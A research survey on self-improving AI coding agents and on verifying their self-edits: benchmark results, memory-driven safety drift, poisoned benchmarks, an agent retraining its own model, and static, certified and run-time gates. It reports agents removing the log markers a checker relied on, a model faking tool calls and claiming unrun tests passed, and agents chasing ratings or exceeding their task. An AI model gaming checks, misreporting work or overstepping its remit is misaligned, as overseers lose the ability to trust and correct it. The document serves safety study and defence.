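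After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved by the best agent had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had learned to view a few lines of a file at a time, replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

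The archive accounts for much of the gain. The system reached only 23% on SWE-bench when Zhang and colleagues made it always edit its latest version, and 39.7% when it always edited the best version so far. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Self-modification also mattered, because the score stopped at 39% when the original agent made all the edits.

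Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the final scaffold raised the SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, with the same substitution, the score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%. That scaffold seems to have been suited to the model used during the search.

The archive is a very permissive gate. It requires that a new agent can edit code, and only about half of the new agents met even that condition. Unlike the gate that Wang and colleagues propose, it does not require a new agent to have a lower error by a safe margin. The main experiment measures only success at coding.

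### The agent that removed the markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its prompt grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and a made-up reply without actually calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed although it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold write markers into the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent scored points for avoiding such imitations, and could reach the maximum of 2 by also using real tools throughout. The system ran for 150 rounds.

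One agent scored 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as deleting invented tool calls from its output. Another reached the perfect score of 2 after two modifications. It removed the code that wrote the markers the checker relied on, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the checker could no longer detect them.

The checker was hidden from the agent and stayed intact. This was still reward tampering, because the code that wrote the markers carried information to the checker and was therefore part of the reward channel. Hiding the checker helped, since Zhang and colleagues saw more cheating when the agents could read it, but it was not enough because the agent could still edit the code that wrote the markers.

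The edit replaced the markers with a tidier record of the same tool calls, and its comments describe a change of format. It does not look like sabotage, since a programmer who had forgotten what the markers were for might have done the same.

### What Hyperagents and the Mendel Gödel Machine change

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the diagnosis step and the agent cannot alter it. This design works for coding because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, which is not true of an agent that gets better at reviewing papers. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies both the task agent and itself in one editable program. In the main experiments, the meta agent still cannot change the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents.

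On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as its predecessor. Its accuracy at judging whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 71%. Part of that rise was trivial, because the first agent scored 0 only for failing to answer in the required format. The older system reached 59% once people had rewritten its diagnosis step for the task, and the difference between the two systems was not statistically significant.

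A transfer test gives better evidence that the agents had learned how to improve agents. The researchers took meta agents that had developed on paper review and robotics and had them build graders for mathematical olympiad solutions. Starting from the untrained task agent, these meta agents raised accuracy from 0 to 62% in 50 rounds, while the original meta agent made no progress in the same number of rounds. The successful meta agents had given themselves a record of past scores and a memory for lessons. In one entry, a meta agent noted that a revision had gone too far and that the reviewer now accepted 94% of papers, which had lowered its accuracy from 61% to 52%.

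The head start had mostly disappeared after 200 rounds in which the meta agents could also change. Systems that began with a transferred agent reached 64%, compared with 61% for those that began from scratch, which was again not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not claim to have shown improvement that accelerates itself.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) change the evidence used to decide each edit. Earlier systems diagnose an agent from one failed attempt at one task. The new system can also compare the same agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. Suppose a failed task depends on six parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. With only the log of that attempt, any of the six could be at fault, and a random guess is right one time in six. If a second task failed for the same reason and uses only two of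 those parts, the fault must be in one of the two, and a random guess is right half the time.

The comparison system was the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parent agents by how well their descendants perform but bases each edit on a single failure. Both systems had the same budget of 200 task evaluations, the same small Qwen model and the same starting agent.

| Benchmark (60 tasks) | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
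|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The five-point lead on SWE-bench amounts to three tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few repeated runs. The lead on Polyglot is much larger. Removing comparisons between agents lowered the Polyglot score to 74.6%, and removing comparisons between tasks lowered it to 79.7%. The scaffold developed on Polyglot also improved results on two other coding benchmarks, and with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro it solved 96.9% of the full Polyglot set.

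Liu and colleagues did not run a dedicated safety audit of the resulting agents. A scaffold that helps an agent solve more tasks may also lead it to carry out harmful requests more often, and a coding score would not measure this.

### Safety that declines with experience

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such side effects in agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow. Nobody attacked these agents, and in most of the tests they were trying only to do their work better.

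The largest fall in refusals came from memory. SE-Agent is a coding agent that summarises its past attempts into strategies and reads them before new tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, let it collect strategies for three rounds on SWE-bench, and then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before it had any strategies to 54.4% afterwards, while the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent did not refuse but the attack still failed.

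The model's weights did not change, so the fall must have come from what the agent read. The experiment compares an agent with strategies to one without, so it cannot show whether the content of the strategies weakened the refusals or whether any long addition to the prompt would have done the same.

A sentence telling the agent to treat its memories as references and to decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the lost refusals. It also cut successful attacks to 13.1%.

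Memory can also lead an agent to misunderstand its job. In a simulated customer-service role, an agent on an older Qwen model behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to offer refunds to get good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. A dishonest customer could deliberately cause the same change with a few generous ratings, which would be reward poisoning.

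In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves, for 40 cases where a shortcut had earned good feedback. With these memories, leading models of 2025 acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. Without any memory, they did so in none. Because the researchers chose memories that would mislead, these figures measure how easily misleading memories influence an agent, not how often agents acquire them.

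Changes to the workflow had a less obvious effect. An automatic optimiser turned a one-step coding agent into one that wrote three answers and picked the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The picking step selected for detail, so it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over a harmless simulation. Nothing in the new workflow explicitly relates to safety, and a reviewer could easily have approved it.

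When small models trained on tasks they had set themselves, their safety declined gradually over 200 steps, even though the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. A later round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. The loss of refusals may therefore be harder to reverse when it is in the weights than when it comes from a stored memory, which a developer can delete.

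### Thompson's compiler and poisoned benchmarks

A compiler turns source code into a program a computer can run, and programmers use an existing compiler to build the next one. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker modifies a compiler so that it adds a secret entrance whenever it compiles the login program. A second modification makes it add both changes whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker can then restore the compiler's original source code, so that anyone who inspects it will find nothing wrong. The altered compiler will still add both changes to the next compiler it builds.

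Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, asked whether a coding agent that builds its own successors is vulnerable to a similar attack. Their attacker can only supply the benchmark on which the agent tests itself, and cannot directly alter the agent or its model. A victim might download such a benchmark from a public site without knowing that someone had altered it.

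The main experiment concerns web certificates, which let a program confirm that it has reached the real site and not an impostor. The poisoned benchmark had five tasks in which the agent wrote code to fetch a page. None of the test servers had a certificate from a recognised authority, so a program could pass only by skipping the certificate check. Skipping it is sometimes legitimate, for instance on a company's internal network, and the tests never explicitly rewarded doing so. A clean benchmark had the same tasks with valid certificates.

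Roesner and Kohno then gave each resulting agent ten new tasks, three times each, on ordinary public sites with valid certificates, where there was no reason to skip the check. The two researchers tested three systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and SICA. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison report in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that SICA raised its score on part of SWE-bench from 17% to 53% by editing itself. Unlike the other two systems, SICA has a committee of three language-model reviewers that examines every proposed change.

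| System | Model | Unsafe programs, first run | Unsafe programs, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 | not run |
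| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Agents that had developed on the clean benchmark wrote no unsafe programs. The poisoned versions of SICA and Hyperagents had added an instruction to their own prompts to switch off the check. Some of these instructions were meant only for use "when needed", but the agents applied them everywhere. The poisoned agents also wrote unsafe code in at least 10 of 15 attempts at larger tasks where fetching a page was incidental, such as installing a package.

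The attack worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine only after Roesner and Kohno rewrote its diagnosis prompt, which a real attacker could not have done. The original prompt asks for general improvements and discourages tools that suit one kind of task, and in preliminary trials the agents never produced the unsafe tool. The rewritten prompt encouraged tools that supply ready-made code. Even then, gpt-oss-120b built an unsafe tool in one run but never used it, and Sonnet 4.5 made certificate checking the default. The original prompt was meant to prevent overfitting to a benchmark and protected against this attack by accident.

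Sonnet 4.5 resisted in one system and failed in the other two, so a capable model is not enough protection. In SICA, the agent running on Sonnet 4.5 described its new instruction as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it. The review committee asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction survived because it passed the tests. Roesner and Kohno also tried adding a reviewer whose only job was to veto security problems. In the first generation, it approved the change on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail the tests. In the next generation, it insisted on restoring the check, and the agent's programs were then safe.

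To test whether the contamination would last, the researchers continued each system's development on other benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 programs were unsafe afterwards.

| System | Clean benchmark | General security benchmark | Benchmark that penalises this weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents | 30 | 30 | 0 |

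The researchers added a certificate task to the general security benchmark, but its wording did not reliably trigger the bad habit, so the agents often passed without losing it. Only a benchmark designed with knowledge of the attack had much effect. Of the three systems, only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA kept a conditional form of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept the unsafe tool alongside a new safe one.

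This persistence is weaker than that of Thompson's compiler, which reinserts the backdoor after someone removes it from the source. The agents merely kept an instruction that did not lower their scores on the clean tests. Anyone who found the instruction in an agent's files could delete it, and there is no evidence that the agent would restore it without the poisoned benchmark.

Most other attempts failed. Roesner and Kohno tried to teach the agents to build into database programs a secret keyword that would release every record. No agent carried the keyword over to new tasks when the benchmark only contained it. When the benchmark required it, one run out of several succeeded, in 12 of 30 programs. The agents usually treated the keyword as a peculiarity of the tests, whereas skipping a certificate check is familiar code with many legitimate uses. Roesner and Kohno had also dropped three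 other weaknesses after preliminary tests. Two later attacks that used similarly familiar shortcuts partly succeeded on all three systems. One of them made agents stop checking the digital signatures on login tokens in 15 to 43 of 48 programs.

All the tasks in these benchmarks pushed the agent in the same direction. An attacker who hid five bad tasks among hundreds of good ones would put less pressure on the agent, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether that would be enough. They also cite experiments by Shi and colleagues in which even limited supervision by simulated humans substantially reduced the decline in self-evolving agents' safety.

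### An agent that replaced its own model

In all the scaffold experiments, the agent had no access to the model's weights. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a test without that restriction. Irregular, an AI lab that tests how agents behave, gave a coding agent a routine maintenance task on an application. The application and the agent ran on the same open-weights model, one whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Without being told to train, modify or replace anything, the agent retrained the model and deployed the new version, which changed both the application and future instances of the agent.

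According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the application used a Qwen model to translate ordinary questions into an invented query language. The agent was told in its prompt that users kept getting wrong answers, asked to make sure the application handled such queries, and given full access to the command line. It could have edited the application's code, but replacing the model was a sensible repair because a model can learn an unfamiliar language through training.

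The replacement had effects nobody had requested. Irregular had planted six invented secrets in the training data, and the new model could reproduce three of them, including an access key and a home address. Anyone who used the application might have been able to extract them without seeing the training data.

In a second test, the researchers trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors. They then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The model would not supply the answers needed for training, so the agent wrote a short program to generate them, and training on these removed the refusal. In this test the agent had been told to reduce refusals, though it had no instruction to retrain the model. This method requires access to weights, training tools and a way to put a new model into service, and Irregular concludes that special controls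 are necessary wherever an agent has all three.

### Deliberate change, drift and selection

To change its goal deliberately, an agent would have to foresee that its successor will pursue a different goal and choose the change with that in mind. None of these experiments tested for such foresight, and a simpler process explains the result in most of them.

Selection is enough to explain the agent that removed the markers. The system produced up to 150 new agents and kept a record of the highest scores. If each edit had a 1% chance of accidentally disabling the check, the chance of this happening at least once in 150 edits would be about 78%. An agent with such an edit would get a perfect score, which would draw attention to it and make it a likely parent for later versions. The agent ignored an instruction not to touch the markers, which is some evidence against an innocent explanation. But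 ignoring an instruction falls far short of planning to deceive a grader, and the innocuous comments in the code are consistent with either explanation.

In the poisoned SICA run, the agent described the change as bad practice and tried to reverse part of it, but the change survived because of its score. An agent's opinion of a modification matters little when a fixed rule outside the agent decides which versions continue. These systems cannot confirm Omohundro's prediction that agents will protect their goals, because the agents proposed successors but did not make the final choice among them.

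The declines that Shao and colleagues measured are better called drift. SE-Agent collected advice on repairing software, and nothing suggests that becoming more willing to write harmful code was one of its goals. The customer-service agent came closer to changing its objective, because after a single rewarded mistake it began to pursue ratings at the company's expense. Like the ignorant agent in the theory, it may never have represented the new habit as a different goal.

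Irregular's agent chose to replace its model, so the modification was deliberate in one sense. But it apparently did so to repair the application, and the change affected its own future instances because they used the same weights as the application. The agent may have overlooked that effect, like Everitt and colleagues' Mars rover. Researchers could test this by running the task under two conditions, one in which the agent and the application share a model and one in which the agent has a separate copy, and telling the agent which applies. If it retrained the application's model equally often in both, the effect on itself probably played no part in the decision.

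A similar comparison could test for goal protection. An agent would choose between two edits that raise its score equally, one of which also gives its successor a different aim. A realistic agent should reject the edit that changes the aim, while an agent that considers only the score should be indifferent. The models in these experiments are weaker than those of late 2026, which may be better at foreseeing the effects of an edit, so the absence of evidence for deliberate goal change is little reassurance.

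The designer's problem is largely the same whatever the agent intended. If the code that wrote the markers had been outside the agent's program, the agent could not have removed it, either by accident or on purpose. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues made the related suggestion that a self-improving system should contain a part it cannot modify, which can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

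## Static analysis of code and networks before they run

The self-improving coding agents tested each new version by running it, which checks only the situations that come up during the test. Static analysis examines a program or network without running it, so one calculation can cover infinitely many inputs, but it often fails to prove things that are true.

### How an analysis covers every input

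The simplest method is interval analysis. It replaces each number in a program with a range that is certain to contain it, then calculates the range of each result from the ranges of its parts. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. The same rule gives a range of −1 to 1 for x − x, which is always 0, because the method does not record that both terms are the same number.

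Suppose a gate has to check that this result stays below 0.5. It cannot prove that from the range −1 to 1, so it rejects the program even though the program satisfies the property. The check is therefore incomplete, but it is sound because the calculated range always contains the true result. This is called over-approximation, because the analysis allows for everything the program can do and some things it can't.

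The analysis can get a tighter range with more computation. If it splits the range of x into quarters and treats each one separately, x − x lies between −0.25 and 0.25 in each quarter, which proves the property. It can also write x as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1, and carry e through the calculation, so that the two terms cancel to exactly 0. Several tools for checking neural networks use sets written in this second form, called zonotopes.

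### The networks and properties that verifiers can handle

Many neural networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero. Suppose one such unit receives x and another receives −x, where x lies between −1 and 1, and the network adds their outputs. Interval analysis puts each output between 0 and 1, and the sum between 0 and 2. But one of the units always outputs zero, so the sum never exceeds 1. Treating positive and negative x as separate cases gives the exact limit, but each unit whose total could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so thirty such units can produce about a billion. Verifiers therefore calculate quick bounds first and split cases only where those bounds are too loose.

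An annual competition tests what these methods can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 benchmarks, containing 3,618 separate problems. The table lists some of the 2026 benchmarks.

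| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | The controller is stable within a given region |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 does not change the label |
| Predictor of the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | The prediction stays in an expected range and moves in the right direction when the inputs shift |
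| Components of databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | The error stays within a limit, and a larger input gives a larger output |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changing between one and all of 150,528 pixel values does not change the label |

The largest of these networks has more parameters than some early language models, but its design is much easier to analyse. The two vision transformers are closer in design to a language model, but they have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. A language model with 7.6 billion parameters is a hundred thousand times larger than these transformers.

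Besides size, another obstacle is stating the property to be checked. Each property in the table relates a range of input numbers to a range of output numbers, and nobody knows how to state "does not follow instructions from strangers" in that form. The competition's new specification language may still help with self-modifying agents, because it can describe several networks in one property. A gate could use it to check whether an agent's new network stays within some distance of the old one.

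Verifiers can be wrong. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect answer and award 10 for a correct one, but they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Most verifiers also model arithmetic as exact, while computers round numbers, so a property proved by a narrow margin may fail on a real machine. An AI coding agent took two months to build Vibecheck, which came second in 2026. If agents can write competitive verifiers, a gate needs a way to use a verifier's results without trusting the verifier.

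### Programs that carry their own proofs

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, designed proof-carrying code for operating-system kernels that have to run code from untrusted sources. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the program's supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. The kernel checks the proof before running the program. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes the general version, in which the host needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority.

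Finding a proof may take much ingenuity, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from the rules. The supplier can therefore use any method to find the proof. If an intruder alters the program on its way to the host, the host rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered program, in which case that program also obeys the policy.

A delivery robot could submit its own updates in this form. If the policy forbade writing to the parcel counter, the gate would need to rely only on the policy and a small proof checker, not on the robot or its tools. The proof would show only that the update doesn't write to the counter.

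The usual methods of proof assume that code in memory stays fixed, so they do not cover programs that change while they run. Shao, Cai and Vaynberg (2007), in *Certified self-modifying code*, dropped this assumption and treated instructions as ordinary data. A proof in their system can state which instructions are in memory at a given moment, and a proof about one part of memory remains valid when the program rewrites another part. They proved the system sound with the proof assistant Coq and used it to certify programs that run on ordinary x86 processors.

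In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Myreen verified a compiler that writes machine code while a program is running. The proof covers the instruction cache, a small store from which a processor may run an old instruction after the program has overwritten it in memory.

Self-modification alone therefore doesn't rule out proof. One proof can cover all the code a compiler will ever generate because the compiler translates by fixed rules, but an agent that invents its edits has no such rules, so each edit needs its own proof.

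### What a check on an agent's edits would catch

The self-modification experiments include changes that a static check should catch and others that it would miss. The coding agent that removed the markers from its log had to edit a particular piece of code. A gate that required this code to stay identical in every version would have rejected the edit. It would also have rejected harmless formatting changes, but that is acceptable when only a few lines are protected.

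Static analysis is harder to apply to the poisoned agents that stopped checking web certificates. Programs usually turn off the check with a recognisable setting, so a search of the agents' programs should find it, though it would also flag legitimate uses on internal networks. In two of the three systems, however, the agent's change to itself was an English sentence in its prompt. A code analyser has no rules for interpreting such a sentence, so it could catch the unsafe programs but not the prompt change that caused them.

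Code analysis would miss most of the decline in refusals, because SE-Agent kept its strategies as text and the optimiser's new workflow contained no line that was unsafe by itself. For Irregular's agent, which retrained its own model, a gate could detect a script that replaces the model's weights, but could not determine from the script which secrets the new weights had memorised.

### Does Rice's theorem make AI unverifiable?

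Some writers argue that these gaps can never close. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, bases the argument on a theorem that Rice published in 1953:

1. A general AI is a program that can carry out any computation.
2. Whether it is safe depends on what it does, not on how its code is written.
3. Some programs are safe and some are not.
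4. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has a property of this kind.
5. No procedure can therefore decide for every AI whether it is safe.

An example shows the reasoning behind Rice's theorem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a robot's program will ever break the speed limit. For any program M, we could write a robot program that runs M to the end with the wheels stopped and then drives above the limit. This robot would break the limit if and only if M finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

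Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to agents that change themselves. Under certain conditions, whether a program will remain safe after its next modification is also a property of what it does, so Rice's theorem applies. A second AI general enough to supervise the first has the same problem.

The argument is valid, but it concerns every possible program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem but argue that designers can choose which programs to build, starting from parts with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. For example, a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input has L bits, a computer could in principle test all 2^L possible inputs. But there are 2^4096 possible black-and-white images of just 64 by 64 pixels, so practical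 verifiers have to use bounds instead.

Melo and colleagues add that an ordinary agent can lose this advantage. Its scaffold calls the language model in a loop until an output ends the task, and nothing guarantees that one will. A fixed limit on the number of steps makes the question decidable again, though answering it may still be impractical.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a procedure can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, given enough time, but objects that a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee for every finite system it might become. No procedure can provide that in general. However, a gate only has to check the proposals it receives, and it may reject any that it cannot prove safe. Rice's theorem rules out a gate that always finishes and is both sound and complete for all programs, but it still allows a sound gate that rejects some safe programs, as interval analysis does.

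For the same reason, Gumbau Mezquita is wrong to conclude that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. Suppose the gate accepts only versions of the robot's program that send their wheel commands through the same proven speed limiter. The robot could learn new routes for years, and every version would stay within the limit. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts such restrictions as a loss of generality, but this robot loses only the ability to exceed the speed limit.

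Another of the paper's theorems is that any checker limited to inspecting behaviour on finitely many inputs will pass some program that misbehaves on the rest. This seriously limits testing but does not apply to interval analysis, which works from the code and covers every x between 0 and 1 at once.

### A candidate that defeats any perfect gate

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply similar reasoning to a gate that should accept only improvements. Let p be the current agent, q a proposed replacement and J the true score, which may be impossible to compute. The gate V always finishes and outputs V(p, q) = 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it. It is sound if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p), and complete if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p). They prove that no gate is both sound and complete for all programs.

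The proof needs only a simple score J, which is 1 for a program that finishes and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 for every other program. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. Let q be a program that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

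- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0. The gate has accepted something that is not an improvement, so it is not sound.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1. The gate has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

The gate always finishes, so q does too, and there is no other case. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted. This candidate is an extreme form of an agent that learns to predict its reviewer.

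Several ways around the theorem fail. A gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals cannot always succeed, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Letting the gate toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time does not help either, because an ordinary program could work through every sequence of tosses and calculate the more likely verdict. Hiding the gate's code makes a bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a program of this kind.

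The theorem is a limited problem for safety because designers can choose which kind of error to allow. A sound gate must reject q and so lose one improvement, while a gate that requires proofs loses infinitely many. To show that q is better than p under this score, a proof must establish that p never outputs 1. If p runs forever, running it for a finite time cannot establish this, and any fixed proof system lacks the needed proof for infinitely many pairs of programs.

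### Guarantees within a time limit

Both guarantees hold again if the gate uses a score it can finish computing. Let the bounded score be 1 if a program outputs 1 within T steps, and let the gate receive at most B proposals, each produced within a fixed time. The gate can then run every proposal for T steps and return one that scores higher than the current agent, if any does. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure never returns a proposal that fails to raise the bounded score, and always returns one when some proposal would raise it.

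The self-referring candidate is no longer a problem. To do the opposite of the gate's verdict, it would have to run the gate, which takes up to T steps on each proposal, so it would run out of time and score 0.

But these guarantees concern only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every update raises the measured score and lowers the true one. Suppose a robot has six delivery tasks, and the gate counts those it completes within ten minutes. The true score counts every task it eventually completes. Each update makes one task fast and another impossible:

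| Version | Fast tasks | Slow tasks | Failed tasks | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because each meets its standard. No update refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it. The gate misses the loss because it cannot distinguish a slow success from a failure. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost deliveries. They do not say how quickly the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the timing of these longer checks.

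### Gates that classify changes and gates that certify a region

Moser and colleagues prove that some candidate defeats every gate, but they do not show how often a gate would fail on ordinary proposals. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies this for random changes to a network's weights. A classifier gate calculates features of each change and uses them to predict whether the change is safe. Scrivens asks whether such a gate can accept an unlimited number of safe changes while its total risk of accepting an unsafe one stays finite.

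Suppose the gate scores each change, and the scores for safe changes follow a bell curve one standard deviation above the curve for unsafe changes. A threshold that lets through 1% of unsafe changes lets through about 9% of safe ones. Tightening the threshold to let through only one unsafe change in a million reduces the share of safe changes accepted to about 87 in a million.

Let δₙ be the share of unsafe changes that the gate accepts at step n. Scrivens proves that the share of safe changes it accepts is at most C δₙ^β, where C is a constant and β is less than 1. If δₙ falls as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, the expected number of safe changes accepted over all time is finite. This result does not cover some slower rates of decrease, such as 1/(n (ln n)²). But for bell curves like those in the example, the number of safe changes accepted within a fixed total risk still grows more slowly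 than any power of the number of steps.

The alternative is to prove that every change to the weights smaller than a certain size is safe. Suppose that weights θ₀ keep a robot at least a distance m from every obstacle in a fixed set of test journeys, and that changing the weights by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d. Any change smaller than r = m/L then moves the path by less than m, so the robot cannot hit an obstacle on those journeys, and the gate only has to measure the size of the change.

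*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) compared classification and verification on a simulated robot whose controller had 240 weights. All 18 classifier gates failed. One accepted 42% of safe changes but also 37% of unsafe ones, and another, which the system kept retraining, rejected every change after step 42. The certified region had m = 0.326 and L = 44.57, giving a radius m/L of about 0.0073. The gate that used this region accepted all 500 changes, and all of them were safe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a simulation.

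The two results are not directly comparable, because the certified gate was tested on much smaller changes than the classifiers. The classifiers were tested on changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight, which gives a typical total size of about 0.155, or 21 times the radius. The certified gate accepts fewer than one in a million changes of that size. The changes it received were about 30 times smaller and all safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well on them.

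The theoretical contrast is also less sharp than Scrivens suggests. The certified gate is itself a rule that accepts some changes and rejects others. It escapes the limit on classifiers only because that limit assumes that any region with a share of the safe changes also contains some unsafe ones. The certified region contains no unsafe changes, so the assumption is false for any gate that can measure the distance from θ₀. A classifier that used this distance could accept the same region. The important difference is that the certified region has been proved safe, while a classifier trained on examples has no such proof.

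The proof depends on L. Scrivens calculated provable values of L for controllers with up to 17,408 weights, but in other experiments estimated it from random trials and multiplied the estimate by a safety factor. In one of these experiments, a simulated arm had to avoid obstacles. The gate accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks in one of the five runs. A valid value of L would have made this impossible, so at least one estimate was probably too low.

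The evidence from language models is weaker still. Scrivens fine-tuned a 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, changing about 1.26 million added weights. The certified region covered 151 steps, and a 50-prompt safety test checked the other 49. The model failed 20 of these tests, and its final score of 0.98 did not count as safe. The margin was apparently the share of prompts the model passed. That share jumps whenever an answer changes from acceptable to unacceptable, so a small change in the weights can reduce the margin by more than any fixed L allows.

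A single region also leaves an agent little room to improve. Scrivens therefore let an agent's weights move towards the edge of their region, ran the full safety check again and drew a new region around the new weights. Over ten regions the simulated robot's score rose by about 10%, but in the reported run its safety margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 as it learned to pass closer to obstacles. The margin grew for the simulated arm without obstacles. Each full check covers only the chosen journeys, so the certificate does not rule out a collision if somebody leaves a trolley in a corridor that was clear in all of them.

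## Run-time verification of actions as they happen

Run-time verification checks a robot's actions as it drives, so it can account for an unexpected trolley. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, considers it well suited to language models because their opaque reasoning and frequent updates make proof before release impractical. A monitor only needs to observe a model's outward behaviour.

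### Traces and verdicts

An event trace is the sequence of events so far, such as "read invoice, ask manager, pay". A specification divides all possible traces, including endless ones, into allowed and forbidden. After each event, the monitor's verdict is "violated" if every continuation of the trace is forbidden, "satisfied" if every continuation is allowed, and "undecided" if some continuations are allowed and others are forbidden.

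A small state machine can check whether an office assistant follows the rule "no payment before approval". The machine has one state for each verdict and starts in "undecided". An approval moves it to "satisfied", a payment moves it to "violated", and any other event leaves it in "undecided". Once it reaches "satisfied" or "violated", it stays there.

| Step | First trace | Verdict | Second trace | Verdict |
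|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoice | Undecided | Read invoice | Undecided |
| 2 | Approval | Satisfied | Payment | Violated |
| 3 | Payment | Satisfied | Approval | Violated |

The late approval in the second trace makes no difference. If the monitor receives the payment request before the bank does, it can block the payment instead of reporting it afterwards.

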